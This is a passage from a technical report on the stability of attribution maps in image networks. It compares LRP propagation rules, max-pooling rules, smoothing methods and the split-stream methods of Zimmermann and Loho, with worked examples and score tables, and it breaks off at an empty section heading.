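Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) introduced the local Lipschitz estimate in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. They let every input value change by up to 0.1 and searched for the worst case with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next trial. Most methods got 200 trials per input. For categorical data, where small perturbations mean little, they compared each example with its neighbours in the test set. The search was so slow on 224 by 224 pixel photographs that they ran it on only a few.

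Both maxima are hard to find because a colour photograph of that size has 150,528 input values, and a few dozen random draws will rarely include the worst-case combination. A published Maximum Sensitivity is therefore a lower bound on the true value.

If an attribution map is discontinuous, the local Lipschitz estimate has no upper limit, because the change in the map at a jump does not shrink with the perturbation. Maximum Sensitivity stays finite even then, as long as the map's values are bounded. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that a low Maximum Sensitivity therefore does not guarantee that the map is continuous.

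Doubling every attribution in a map also doubles all three scores, so a comparison between rules is only fair if the tester first rescales the maps.

### A near-tie in one window

Suppose a pooling window holds the activations (4, 3.9, 2, 1) and its output receives a relevance of 10. A slight perturbation changes the activations to (3.9, 4, 2, 1).

| Rule | Before | After | Summed absolute change |
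|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 0, 0 | 20 |
| Proportional | 3.67, 3.58, 1.83, 0.92 | 3.58, 3.67, 1.83, 0.92 | 0.18 |
| Equal-share | 2.5 each | 2.5 each | 0 |

The window outputs 4 both times, so the layers above receive the same input. If the second activation starts at 3.99 instead of 3.9, the winner-take-all map still changes by 20, but the proportional map changes by 0.018. The summed absolute change in the activations is 0.2 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. The Lipschitz ratio therefore rises from 100 to 1,000 for winner-take-all but stays at about 0.9 for proportional sharing.

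Winner-take-all is more stable than proportional sharing when no other value in the window is close to the largest. If a window changes from (4, 3, 2, 1) to (4, 3.1, 2, 1), the winner-take-all map stays the same, while the proportional map changes by 0.14. Winner-take-all could therefore score better on Average Sensitivity if perturbations rarely change which value is largest, even though proportional sharing scores better on Maximum Sensitivity.

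Proportional sharing can be unstable too, in windows where all activations are close to zero. If the activations change from (0.01, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0.01, 0, 0), the proportional-sharing map also changes by 20. This should matter little in practice, because most rules for weighted sums assign very little relevance to a window with such a small output.

The change in the pixel map is usually smaller than the change in the window because neighbouring units in a convolutional layer have overlapping patches. If the two competing units each spread their relevance evenly over a three-by-three patch, their patches share six of the nine positions, and the change of 20 shrinks to 6.7 one layer down.

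### Jumps at ReLU units and pooling windows

Gibaru and Nyiri worked out where attribution maps are discontinuous in networks of ReLU and max-pooling units. The argument for LRP-0 considers a ReLU unit that is about to switch off.

1. The unit's positive and negative contributions almost cancel, so its activation is close to zero.
2. The relevance it receives is its activation times a factor from the layers above, so this is close to zero too.
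3. LRP-0 divides that relevance by the activation and multiplies it by each contribution. The two small numbers cancel, and each input receives its full contribution times the factor.
4. Once the unit is off, it passes nothing back. The full amounts from step 3 disappear at once.

The size of the jump therefore depends on the contributions that cancel, not on the size of the perturbation. LRP-z+ avoids the jump because its denominator in step 3 is the sum of the positive contributions, which is not close to zero.

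The toy network from the start shows both cases. Its logit is $2(x_1 + x_2)$ plus the activation of unit B, which is $2x_1 - 3x_2$ or zero if that is negative. When the first pixel $x_1$ is 2, B switches off once the second pixel $x_2$ reaches 1.333.

| | Second pixel at 1.33 | Second pixel at 1.34 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 6.67 | 6.68 |
| LRP-0 map | 8, −1.33 | 4, 2.68 |
| LRP-z+ map | 4.01, 2.66 | 4, 2.68 |
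| Gradient | 4, −1 | 2, 2 |
| Drop in the logit when each pixel is set to zero | 4.01, −1.33 | 4, −1.32 |

The LRP-0 map changes by 8 in total and the LRP-z+ map by 0.03.

Other rules for weighted sums lie between these two. LRP-γ is also continuous at this point if γ is positive, because its denominator stays away from zero. LRP-ε replaces the jump with a steep slope. With an ε of 0.001, most of the change happens while the activation falls from a few thousandths to zero, so in practice the slope is hardly different from a jump.

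LRPN, the version of LRP-αβ that conserves relevance, is also continuous except when a lower unit switches on and makes the first negative contribution to a unit above. The lower unit then immediately receives the entire fixed share for negative contributions. In one of Gibaru and Nyiri's small examples, with the weights 2 and −1, this changes the map from (6, 2, 2) to (22, −16, 4), while LRP-z+ stays continuous.

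If a max-pooling layer uses winner-take-all, the explanation can jump when the winning unit changes, whichever rule is used for weighted sums. All of the window's relevance moves from the units and pixels behind the old winner to those behind the new one. The pixel map stays the same only if the window has no relevance or both units would distribute it identically. Proportional sharing avoids this jump as long as the window contains a nonzero activation.

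### How large the jumps are

The theorem describes one switch at a time, whereas real perturbations cause many at once. Gibaru and Nyiri therefore added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs and recomputed the maps for VGG-16. This noise is hundreds of times smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. It changed the median logit by only 0.000005, but it switched 176 of the 13.6 million ReLU units and changed which input was largest in 2,785 pooling windows.

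| Rule | Median change in the map |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1.5% |
| LRPN with activity weights | 0.11% |
| LRPN with weights 2, −1 | 0.073% |
| LRP-z+ | 0.06% |

VGG-16 has about 1.5 million pooling windows, so the position of the maximum changed in roughly one in 550 windows, while only one in 77,000 ReLU units switched on or off. Near-ties for the maximum are probably common because neighbouring positions in a smooth part of a photograph have similar activations.

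The 2,785 winner changes and the gradual changes together moved the LRP-z+ map by only 0.06%. If they moved the LRP-0 map by a similar percentage, the 176 ReLU switches would account for nearly all of its 1.5% change. A single ReLU switch would then change the LRP-0 map by about 0.008% on average, roughly 400 times as much as a single winner change (about 0.00002%). This estimate may be too high, because LRP-0 can also make winner changes larger by passing on big positive and negative values that nearly cancel. Even so, the typical ReLU jump under LRP-0 seems to be much larger than the typical pooling jump under the other rules.

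A likely reason is that two nearly tied activations often respond to almost the same pattern one position apart. Moving relevance between them shifts part of the map by about a pixel in the lowest layers, but can shift it by 16 pixels in the highest pooling layer of VGG-16.

All the maps in the test used winner-take-all, so the test does not measure how much proportional sharing would help. It also used much weaker noise than a typical robustness score, so the percentages may not carry over to one. The gap between LRP-z+ and the weights 2 and −1 was small in this test, whereas in the comparison by Pahde and colleagues, the α2β1 composite had a worse sensitivity than ε+ on all four networks, often by a wide margin. Jumps from newly negative contributions could explain part of that difference, but they are barely visible at the noise level used here.

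### Value bounds and averaged maps

A second line of theory concerns how far a map's values can spread. In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) studied averages of maps computed from several altered copies of an image. Such averages are common in medical imaging, where people vary the colours of a scan to check whether the result holds.

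By Hoeffding's inequality, if a pixel's attribution always lies in an interval of width $D$, the average of $m$ independent maps differs from its expected value by more than $t$ with probability at most $2\exp(-2t^2 m / D^2)$. The typical deviation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ for every method, so halving it takes four times as many maps, but $D$ differs between methods.

For the gradient, their bound on $D$ is a product of the weight norms of all the layers, where the norm measures the overall size of a layer's weights. For LRP-αβ with $\alpha = 1 + \beta$ and $n$ layers, it contains no weights at all:

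$$D = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \beta = 0 \\ 2^{n-1} (1 + 2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1} & \text{if } \beta > 0 \end{cases}$$

The scale of the weights cancels out because the rule divides each contribution by the sum of the contributions of the same sign, so doubling all the weights of a unit leaves its shares unchanged. This cancellation assumes that the backward pass starts with a relevance of 1. If it starts with the logit, larger weights in the last layer still enlarge the whole map.

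LRP-γ has a bound that doesn't depend on weight norms only if, at each unit, the negative contributions add up in magnitude to less than $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times the positive ones. An active ReLU unit without a bias meets this condition for any γ above 1, but a GELU unit with a negative sum may not.

These bounds are too loose for choosing how many maps to average. For α2β1 and 16 layers, $D$ is about 3.2 billion. Even for β = 0, the total relevance of 1 is spread over the 50,176 pixels of a standard photograph, an average of about 0.00002 per pixel. To guarantee an error no larger than that for a given pixel with 95% probability, the formula requires about 4.6 billion maps.

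Their experiments suggest that the methods differ mostly in scale. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they computed two averages from separate, equally large sets of noisy copies and measured the distance between the averages. The table shows how many times larger the median distance was for the squared gradient than for LRP, with 25 copies per average.

| Network | β = 0, raw maps | β = 0, rescaled | β = 1, raw maps | β = 1, rescaled |
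|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 447 | 2.2 | 69 | 1.0 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 2,378 | 3.3 | 726 | 1.3 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | 14,156 | 3.3 | 1,945 | 1.5 |

Rescaling both averages to the same norm removes most of the gap, though β = 0 keeps a clear advantage. The theory covers only the raw maps. The rescaled columns are more relevant to someone who looks at a heatmap, because software rescales heatmaps for display.

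The supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder et al., CVPR 2026) adds a faithfulness test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the same three networks. Faithfulness got worse when β was too high or γ too low. Positive and negative relevance also grow most from layer to layer at these settings, so stability and faithfulness do not conflict here.

Whether a γ value is too low depends on the network. For Swin-V2-Tiny, a transformer, the supplement gives γ = 10 as an example of too low a value and γ = 1,000 as an appropriate one. On VGG-16, Maeß and colleagues found the best faithfulness at γ = 0.30.

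### Smoothing the activation function

Tests with random noise underestimate how much a map can change. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) searched for perturbations that turn the map of one photograph into the map of another, in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. They minimised the difference from the target map plus a penalty for any change in the network's output. On VGG-16, with 100 images per method, this worked for all six methods they tried, including LRP with z+ in all layers but the first. The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals, and their classification did not change.

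Continuity at ReLU units does not protect LRP-z+ from a deliberate attack. A continuous map can still change steeply, and an attacker can combine many small changes that would mostly cancel out under random noise.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the effect by the shape of the network's function. Images with the same output form a surface in the space of images, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short move along it can greatly change the gradient's direction. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the bending is infinitely sharp.

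They therefore replace each ReLU with a softplus function when they compute the map:

$$\mathrm{softplus}(z) = \frac{1}{s} \ln\left(1 + e^{sz}\right)$$

Papers usually call the softplus parameter β, but this report uses $s$ to avoid confusion with LRP-αβ. As $s$ grows, softplus approaches the ReLU. Between two images on a surface of constant output, the normalised gradient changes by at most $s$ times a constant times their distance along that surface. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) relates this bound to the second derivative of softplus, which is at most $s/4$, and notes that the bound becomes infinite for a ReLU.

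In the toy network, using softplus with $s = 1$ at unit B changes the Gradient×Input map to (6.01, 0.66) when the second pixel is 1.33 and to (5.98, 0.69) when it is 1.34. This removes the jump, but the new map falls between the two LRP-0 maps in the earlier table instead of matching either.

The proof covers only the gradient. In experiments, lowering $s$ also restored the original maps of manipulated images for the other methods, including LRP, and a value around 1 worked well. But replacing only the ReLU units leaves the hard maximum in each pooling window, so the map can still change abruptly when a different input becomes the largest.

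### Averaging over noisy images

SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies of the image also works for LRP and smooths the jumps caused by pooling. In the near-tie above, suppose each activation gets independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.35. The activation of 4 is then larger than the activation of 3.9 in about 58% of the copies. After the two values swap positions, the position that originally held the 4 has the larger activation in about 42% of the copies. The averaged winner-take-all map therefore changes by about 3.2 instead of 20.

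*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a general upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of SmoothGrad's map. The bound is the largest gradient of the network divided by $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. More noise lowers this limit on how sharply the map can change with the input, and the limit does not depend on the number of pixels.

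Yeh and colleagues found that, on ImageNet, averaging reduced the Maximum Sensitivity of Gradient×Input from 1.16 to 0.59, and that of Guided Backpropagation multiplied by the input from 1.09 to 0.41. On CIFAR-10, however, the value for Gradient×Input stayed at 1.15.

They also measured infidelity, the mean squared difference between the change in output that a map predicts for a perturbation and the actual change. Averaging did not worsen infidelity for any of these methods and often improved it. However, Sarpong and Commey point out a remaining tension between describing the network at one image and describing its average behaviour around that image, which is mainly what an averaged map does.

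Softplus also takes less computation than SmoothGrad. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50 noisy copies of the input per map, whereas softplus needs only one forward and backward pass. In their experiments, the two methods made maps about equally resistant to manipulation.

### When the model itself changes

A stable map is not always desirable. Yeh and colleagues object that the model itself may be sensitive to the perturbation, in which case an unchanged map fails to reflect a real change in the model's behavior.

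Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model wants to see every influence on the output, including noisy pixels that matter for one image but not for a similar one. Someone who wants to learn about the subject of the images needs the features the model uses consistently, and may reasonably demand a map even more stable than the model.

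Keeping only perturbations that leave the output almost unchanged does not rule out large changes in the gradient. In the toy network, the logit moves from 6.67 to 6.68, but the gradient for the second pixel changes from −1 to 2, so brightening that pixel lowers the logit before the perturbation and raises it afterwards. The jump in the LRP-0 map correctly reflects this change, which the LRP-z+ map does not show at all.

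However, the jump is misleading for a user who wants to know what each pixel contributed. The effects of setting each pixel to zero barely change, from (4.01, −1.33) to (4, −1.32). ReLU and max-pooling networks have continuous outputs, so the effect of setting a pixel to zero cannot jump, although a jump in the map can reflect a real change in the gradient.

Yeh and colleagues prove a related result for infidelity. If a map is much more sensitive than the network's output around some image, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby. But a stable map can still be wrong everywhere in the neighbourhood. For example, LRP-z+ gives the second pixel a relevance of about 2.7 on both sides of the switch, although removing that pixel would raise the logit in both cases.

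## Two max-pooling rules compared in the same network

Most experiments described so far varied the rule for weighted sums but not the max-pooling rule. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) compared two max-pooling rules while keeping the network, layer and attribution method fixed. One rule is winner-take-all. The other makes sense only after one rewrites the network in an unusual form, and it is neither proportional nor equal sharing.

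Few studies isolate the pooling rule in this way. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) also object to the abrupt changes that the winner-take-all rule causes in an attribution map. But they soften the backward pass at the ReLU units and the max-pooling layers at once, so their main comparison cannot show how much of the improvement comes from pooling.

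### Splitting a network into two streams

Zimmermann and Loho replace each activation with a pair of numbers, $a^+$ and $a^-$, whose difference is the original activation. They also split the weights $W$ into their positive part $W^+$ and the size of their negative part $W^-$, so that $W = W^+ - W^-$. The next layer's weighted sums are then

$$z^+ = W^+ a^+ + W^- a^-, \qquad z^- = W^- a^+ + W^+ a^-$$

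Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) = \max(a, b) - b$, the ReLU step replaces the pair $(z^+, z^-)$ with $(\max(z^+, z^-), z^-)$. The first numbers of all the pairs form the positive stream, and the second numbers form the negative stream. At the output, the positive stream minus the negative stream equals the original logit.

In the toy network with pixel values 2 and 1, unit B has weights 2 and −3. Its positive sum is 4 and its negative sum is 3, so its pair is (4, 3) and the difference is 1, as before. Unit A has the pair (3, 0). The logit is 2A + B, which gives 10 in the positive stream and 3 in the negative stream, a difference of 7. If the second pixel rises to 2, B's sums become 4 and 6 and its pair becomes (6, 6). The difference is zero because B is now inactive, but the pair still contains the negative sum of 6 that made it inactive.

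Both streams use only non-negative weights, so each is convex and monotone (raising an input never lowers the output). Zimmermann and Loho made an earlier construction numerically stable enough for attribution. *DCEmbed* (2026), an optimisation paper, gives almost the same recursion and credits it to Awasthi and colleagues.

Nothing cancels within a stream, so activations can grow large enough to cause numerical errors. Without countermeasures, activations in the late layers of VGG-16 reached the order of 10¹⁸, with errors of around 10⁹. Zimmermann and Loho therefore multiply a layer's activations by 0.1 whenever any of them exceeds 10, then adjust the pairs so that their differences match the original activations.

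They compute three kinds of map from the streams:

- SplitGrad averages the streams' gradients over the channels of a layer.
- SplitCAM multiplies the gradients by the activations and adds up the channels. It adapts LayerCAM, which does the same with the original network and then sets negative values to zero.
- SplitLRP runs the ε rule through both streams, starting from the positive output.

The pooling comparison uses maps that stop at two intermediate layers of VGG-16, numbered 14 and 26 in PyTorch. Zimmermann and Loho selected these layers with 50 validation photographs. Layer 26 is close to the top, and its map has only 14 by 14 positions. Only one max-pooling layer lies above it, compared with three above layer 14.

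### Pooling pairs of numbers

At a max-pooling layer, each position $i$ of the window holds a pair $(a_i^+, a_i^-)$, and the output must be a pair whose difference is the largest original activation. Zimmermann and Loho's convexity-preserving rule is

$$a^+ = \max_j \Big( a_j^+ + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i^- \Big), \qquad a^- = \sum_i a_i^-$$

The term for position $j$ equals its original activation plus $a^-$, the sum of all the negative parts. The position with the largest activation therefore has the largest term, and subtracting $a^-$ from that term leaves the original activation.

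The window with activations 4, 3, 2 and 1 might hold the pairs (9, 5), (5, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 3). The negative parts add up to 11. Adding 11 to each activation gives the four terms 15, 14, 13 and 12, so the output pair is (15, 11). Winner-take-all passes on the pair with the largest difference, here (9, 5). Both output pairs have a difference of 4.

The winner-take-all rule does not preserve monotonicity or convexity. If the second pair changes from (5, 2) to (7, 2), its activation rises to 5 and it becomes the winner. The winner-take-all output then changes from (9, 5) to (7, 2), so the positive stream falls even though one of its inputs rose. Under the convexity-preserving rule, the positive stream rises from 15 to 16.

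The convexity-preserving rule has a numerical drawback because it adds up the negative parts of the whole window. If these parts are about equal, the negative stream roughly quadruples at each of VGG-16's five pooling layers. The rule also makes the streams depend on positions that did not determine the maximum.

The network was split to get monotone streams, so giving them up is a real drawback. The follow-up *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives gradients and LRP-αβ from a two-player game. It uses a related split but still sends everything at a max-pooling layer to the winning input.

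### What α changes in the backward pass

Gradients in the streams grow too, so Zimmermann and Loho shift them at every layer. Let $P$ be the gradient for the positive number of a pair and $N$ the gradient for the negative number. The shift subtracts the same amount from both:

$$P \leftarrow P - \alpha (P + N), \qquad N \leftarrow N - \alpha (P + N)$$

This α is unrelated to the one in LRP-αβ. Setting α = 0 applies no shift and gives the streams' own gradient, while α = 0.5 gives a multiple of the original network's gradient. In their conference slides, Zimmermann and Loho call the values in between, represented by 0.40 and 0.35, the "sweet spot".

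Each shift leaves $P - N$ unchanged and multiplies $P + N$ by $1 - 2\alpha$, so $P + N$ is zero at α = 0.5. Suppose the values $P$ and $N$ arrive at a window's output. Differentiating either rule gives the winning position $P$ for its positive number and $N$ for its negative number. Every other position gets 0 for both numbers under winner-take-all. Under the convexity-preserving rule, it gets 0 for its positive number and $P + N$ for its negative number, because its negative number appears in both outputs. The two rules therefore give the same gradients at α = 0.5.

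The next table shows one shift, starting from $P = 1$ and $N = 0$. One version of SplitGrad uses half the difference between a position's two gradients, which the last three columns show.

| α | $P$ and $N$ after the shift | Winner, either rule | Other positions, convexity-preserving | Other positions, winner-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.6, −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
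| 0.30 | 0.7, −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Like equal sharing, the convexity-preserving rule treats all the losing positions alike, whatever their activations, but it gives each of them the whole sum instead of dividing it. The experiment therefore doesn't test the equal-share or the proportional rule from the earlier sections.

The shifts compound in a deep network. Zimmermann and Loho prove that, for layers of weighted sums and ReLUs, $P + N$ at a unit equals a number that depends only on the absolute weights of the later layers, multiplied by $1 - 2\alpha$ for each shift so far. This factor is 0.2 for α = 0.40 and 0.4 for α = 0.30, so $P + N$ is 32 times as large for 0.30 as for 0.40 after five shifts, and 1,024 times after ten. A small change in α can therefore turn a negligible difference between the pooling rules into a large one.

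### The paired scores

Zimmermann and Loho scored both rules on 566 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object masks. They used four scores from Quantus: the Pointing Game, Attribution Localisation, Maximum Sensitivity (with 25 random perturbations per photograph) and Pixel Flipping. Pixel Flipping, a faithfulness score, replaces 112 pixels at a time with the image's mean, starting with the most relevant, and adds up the drop in the logit over the first 20% of the pixels.

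Higher is better for all four scores except Maximum Sensitivity. In each cell, the first number is for winner-take-all and the second for the convexity-preserving rule. The first table covers layer 26.

| Method and α | Pointing Game | Attribution Localisation | Pixel Flipping | Maximum Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitGrad, 0.50 | 0.898 / 0.898 | 0.543 / 0.543 | 1.53 / 1.53 | 0.616 / 0.617 |
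| SplitGrad, 0.40 | 0.947 / 0.947 | 0.605 / 0.604 | 1.58 / 1.59 | 0.440 / 0.443 |
| SplitGrad, 0.35 | 0.956 / 0.910 | 0.617 / 0.522 | 1.45 / 1.37 | 0.238 / 0.386 |
| SplitGrad, 0.30 | 0.889 / 0.283 | 0.535 / 0.425 | 1.32 / 0.24 | 0.334 / 0.062 |
| SplitGrad, 0 | 0.401 / 0.641 | 0.449 / 0.456 | 1.25 / 0.58 | 0.028 / 0.008 |
| SplitCAM, 0.50 | 0.868 / 0.894 | 0.550 / 0.560 | 1.61 / 1.59 | 0.691 / 0.674 |
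| SplitCAM, 0.40 | 0.938 / 0.935 | 0.635 / 0.636 | 1.58 / 1.59 | 0.457 / 0.452 |
| SplitCAM, 0.35 | 0.933 / 0.647 | 0.663 / 0.402 | 1.50 / 0.91 | 0.265 / 0.373 |
| SplitCAM, 0.30 | 0.613 / 0.825 | 0.403 / 0.498 | 0.85 / 1.28 | 0.251 / 0.110 |
| SplitCAM, 0 | 0.855 / 0.860 | 0.513 / 0.511 | 1.51 / 1.36 | 0.120 / 0.106 |

The second table gives the same scores for layer 14.

| Method and α | Pointing Game | Attribution Localisation | Pixel Flipping | Maximum Sensitivity |
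|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitGrad, 0.50 | 0.820 / 0.820 | 0.540 / 0.540 | 2.19 / 2.19 | 0.858 / 0.862 |
| SplitGrad, 0.40 | 0.820 / 0.818 | 0.540 / 0.533 | 2.19 / 2.12 | 0.858 / 0.848 |
| SplitGrad, 0.35 | 0.832 / 0.795 | 0.501 / 0.505 | 1.87 / 1.34 | 0.088 / 0.110 |
| SplitGrad, 0.30 | 0.813 / 0.800 | 0.494 / 0.493 | 1.83 / 1.30 | 0.068 / 0.066 |
| SplitGrad, 0 | 0.790 / 0.797 | 0.486 / 0.485 | 1.77 / 1.19 | 0.048 / 0.030 |
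| SplitCAM, 0.50 | 0.825 / 0.825 | 0.536 / 0.536 | 2.41 / 2.42 | 1.057 / 1.055 |
| SplitCAM, 0.40 | 0.827 / 0.843 | 0.543 / 0.563 | 2.41 / 2.41 | 1.049 / 1.014 |
| SplitCAM, 0.35 | 0.788 / 0.776 | 0.534 / 0.536 | 1.90 / 1.50 | 0.162 / 0.163 |
| SplitCAM, 0.30 | 0.781 / 0.769 | 0.529 / 0.527 | 1.86 / 1.51 | 0.163 / 0.159 |
| SplitCAM, 0 | 0.770 / 0.776 | 0.523 / 0.521 | 1.87 / 1.51 | 0.163 / 0.156 |

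The rows for α = 0.50 agree with the theory. Both rules get the same localisation scores for SplitGrad at both layers and for SplitCAM at layer 14. SplitCAM at layer 26 is an exception because it multiplies the gradient by the positive stream's activations, which depend on the pooling rule in the forward pass. At layer 14, it uses the original activations. The small differences in Maximum Sensitivity probably come from the random perturbations.

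### Is winner-take-all mostly better?

Zimmermann and Loho see the biggest effect of the pooling rule at α = 0.30 and 0.35, and they conclude that winner-take-all is mostly stronger there across all methods and metrics. With two methods, two layers, two values of α and four scores, this covers 32 comparisons. Winner-take-all has the better score in 23 of them, but its lead depends on the type of score:

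| Score | Winner-take-all better | Convexity-preserving better |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing Game | 7 | 1 |
| Pixel Flipping | 7 | 1 |
| Attribution Localisation | 5 | 3 |
| Maximum Sensitivity | 4 | 4 |

The summary is therefore clearly right for the Pointing Game and Pixel Flipping. It holds only narrowly for Attribution Localisation, where winner-take-all does better in five comparisons, but by less than 0.002 in two of them. It does not hold for Maximum Sensitivity, where winner-take-all does better in all four comparisons at α = 0.35 and worse in all four at 0.30, though some of the gaps are tiny.

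For SplitGrad at layer 26 and α = 0.30, the most relevant position is on the object in 503 of the 566 photographs with winner-take-all, but in only 160 with the convexity-preserving rule. The convexity-preserving rule has a far better Maximum Sensitivity, 0.062 against 0.334, but this stability is hardly an advantage when the most relevant position is usually off the object.

With SplitCAM, the localisation result is reversed at the same layer and α. The object is found in 467 photographs under the convexity-preserving rule and 347 under winner-take-all. The neighbouring rows show a possible reason. As α falls from 0.40 to 0, the Pointing Game score drops and then recovers under both rules, but among the tested values it is lowest at 0.35 for the convexity-preserving rule and at 0.30 for winner-take-all. The difference at 0.30 may therefore arise because the score has already recovered under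 the convexity-preserving rule.

The low point may occur because the part of the gradient that depends on $P + N$ partly cancels the original gradient when the two are similar in size. The convexity-preserving rule passes $P + N$ to more positions, so its low point could occur at a higher α.

Zimmermann and Loho repeated the SplitCAM comparison with two other treatments of the forward pass and found the reversal at layer 26 both times. Without stabilisation, winner-take-all led by 0.871 to 0.378 on the Pointing Game at α = 0.35 but trailed by 0.344 to 0.451 at α = 0.30. When they shifted the activations instead of scaling them, it led by 0.924 to 0.565 at α = 0.35 and trailed by 0.604 to 0.843 at α = 0.30. The scaling is therefore unlikely to have caused the reversal.

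In the unstabilised version, the two rules should give the same map for SplitCAM at layer 14 and α = 0.50, but winner-take-all scored 0.849 and the convexity-preserving rule 0.775. The likely reason is rounding errors in the larger activations under the convexity-preserving rule.

Comparing the two rules at one shared α can be misleading because α affects them differently. A fairer comparison uses the α at which each rule gets its best Pointing Game score. For SplitGrad, winner-take-all then leads by 0.956 to 0.947 at layer 26 and by 0.832 to 0.820 at layer 14. For SplitCAM, it leads by 0.938 to 0.935 at layer 26 but trails by 0.827 to 0.843 at layer 14. Each of these gaps amounts to at most nine photographs.

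Zimmermann and Loho give no confidence intervals for these scores. In *Playing the Network Backward*, the 95% intervals for the Pointing Game on 565 ImageNet-S photographs mostly extend 0.02 to 0.04 on either side of the score. Those intervals are for other methods on another network, and a paired test on the same photographs can detect smaller differences. Still, gaps of 0.003 to 0.016 are weak evidence for either rule. The gap between 0.889 and 0.283 is far too large to be due to chance.

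### Stable maps at α = 0

Maximum Sensitivity is best at α = 0 in seven of the eight combinations of method, layer and rule. The exception is SplitCAM at layer 14 with winner-take-all, where it hardly changes between α = 0.35 and α = 0. For SplitGrad at layer 26 with winner-take-all, it improves from 0.616 at α = 0.50 to 0.028 at α = 0, but the Pointing Game score falls from 0.898 to 0.401, which is below the 0.458 for a random map in the same study.

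The formula for $P + N$ may explain the map's stability. The sum depends on the weights and on α but not on the photograph. The closer α is to 0, the more this fixed quantity outweighs the original gradient, which differs between photographs. The map still depends on which units are inactive and which positions win the max-pooling, but a slight perturbation changes few of these. Much of the map's stability would then come from the part with the least information about the image.

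The best compromise value of α lies between the extremes and depends on the pooling rule. With winner-take-all, lowering α from 0.50 to 0.35 improves SplitGrad's two localisation scores and its Maximum Sensitivity at layer 26, but slightly worsens its Pixel Flipping score. With the convexity-preserving rule, 0.35 is too low for SplitCAM at the same layer, because its Pointing Game score drops from 0.935 at α = 0.40 to 0.647 at α = 0.35.

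### Other pairs and missing evidence

The study's larger results table contains two more direct comparisons on VGG-16. For SplitGrad at layer 12 with α = 0.40, winner-take-all is slightly better on the Pointing Game (0.883 against 0.873) and clearly better on Pixel Flipping (1.76 against 1.46), but much worse on Maximum Sensitivity (0.651 against 0.364). The choice of rule can therefore affect robustness even at an α where the two rules almost agree elsewhere.

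For SplitLRP at layer 7, the convexity-preserving rule has the better Pointing Game score, 0.857 against 0.836, while the two rules score nearly the same on Pixel Flipping and on Maximum Sensitivity. SplitLRP always sends relevance back to the winning position, so the rules differ only in the forward pass for this method. This fits the idea that the large effects in the other methods arise in the backward pass.

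All the direct comparisons come from VGG-16. Zimmermann and Loho also tested their methods on ResNet-18, but report only winner-take-all versions for it. ResNet-18 has a single max-pooling layer, near the input, so the backward pass for maps from its later layers would not involve max pooling. The SplitGrad results for layer 26 of VGG-16 depend on the rule at only one of the network's five pooling layers, so they may not predict the results for a pixel-level LRP map, where relevance passes through all five.

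The abstract of *Hidden Monotonicity* claims improvements in all of Quantus's metric categories, but the paper gives scores only for localisation, faithfulness and robustness. Zimmermann and Loho describe SplitCAM maps from the middle layers as low in entropy but don't report a value. Lower entropy is the firmest theoretical prediction for winner-take-all, and this experiment could have tested it with little extra work.

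## Why scores from different studies are hard to compare

Besides the propagation rule, researchers choose which layer to read the map from, how to treat negative values, what value to replace removed pixels with, and how to set up each metric. These choices can change a score as much as changing the rule does.

### The layer at which the map stops

LRP can stop at any layer before it reaches the pixels, and software then enlarges the resulting array to the size of the image. Zimmermann and Loho's VGG-16 results include scores for LRP-γ (γ = 0.25) and LayerCAM at two layers each, measured on the 566 photographs from their pooling comparison.

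| Method and layer | Pointing Game | Attribution Localisation | Pixel Flipping | Maximum Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-γ, layer 0 | 0.680 | 0.615 | 1.918 | 0.519 |
| LRP-γ, layer 14 | 0.611 | 0.577 | 2.255 | 0.491 |
| LayerCAM, layer 2 | 0.855 | 0.580 | 2.191 | 5.508 |
| LayerCAM, layer 14 | 0.798 | 0.576 | 2.474 | 2.656 |

Moving LRP-γ from layer 0 to layer 14 lowers its Pointing Game score by about 39 photographs and improves its Pixel Flipping score by 18%. By comparison, the two pooling rules in the previous section differed by at most nine photographs when each used its best α. The choice of layer also determines how many of the network's max-pooling layers the test covers.

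The effect can reverse in another network. On ResNet-18, moving LayerCAM to a late layer raises its Pointing Game score from 0.865 to 0.971 and lowers its Pixel Flipping score from 1.428 to 0.890.

Zimmermann and Loho selected the layers using their 50 validation photographs. For each method they tuned, they tried every layer and decided at each one whether to take absolute values. They then picked the version with the best average rank on the two localisation scores and the one with the best average rank on Pixel Flipping. This is presumably why each method in the table has one row that localises better and one that does better on Pixel Flipping.

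The final scores come from photographs that were not used for tuning, which protects them against overfitting. The comparison is still uneven, because Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and several other methods were not tuned and each used one fixed layer. If a method's scores at ten layers have a standard deviation of 0.05, the best score is typically about 0.08 above their average, so a tuned method could beat an equally good untuned one by that much. The tuned methods were not treated equally either, since the split methods had additional settings to tune.

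### Comparing methods at the same layer

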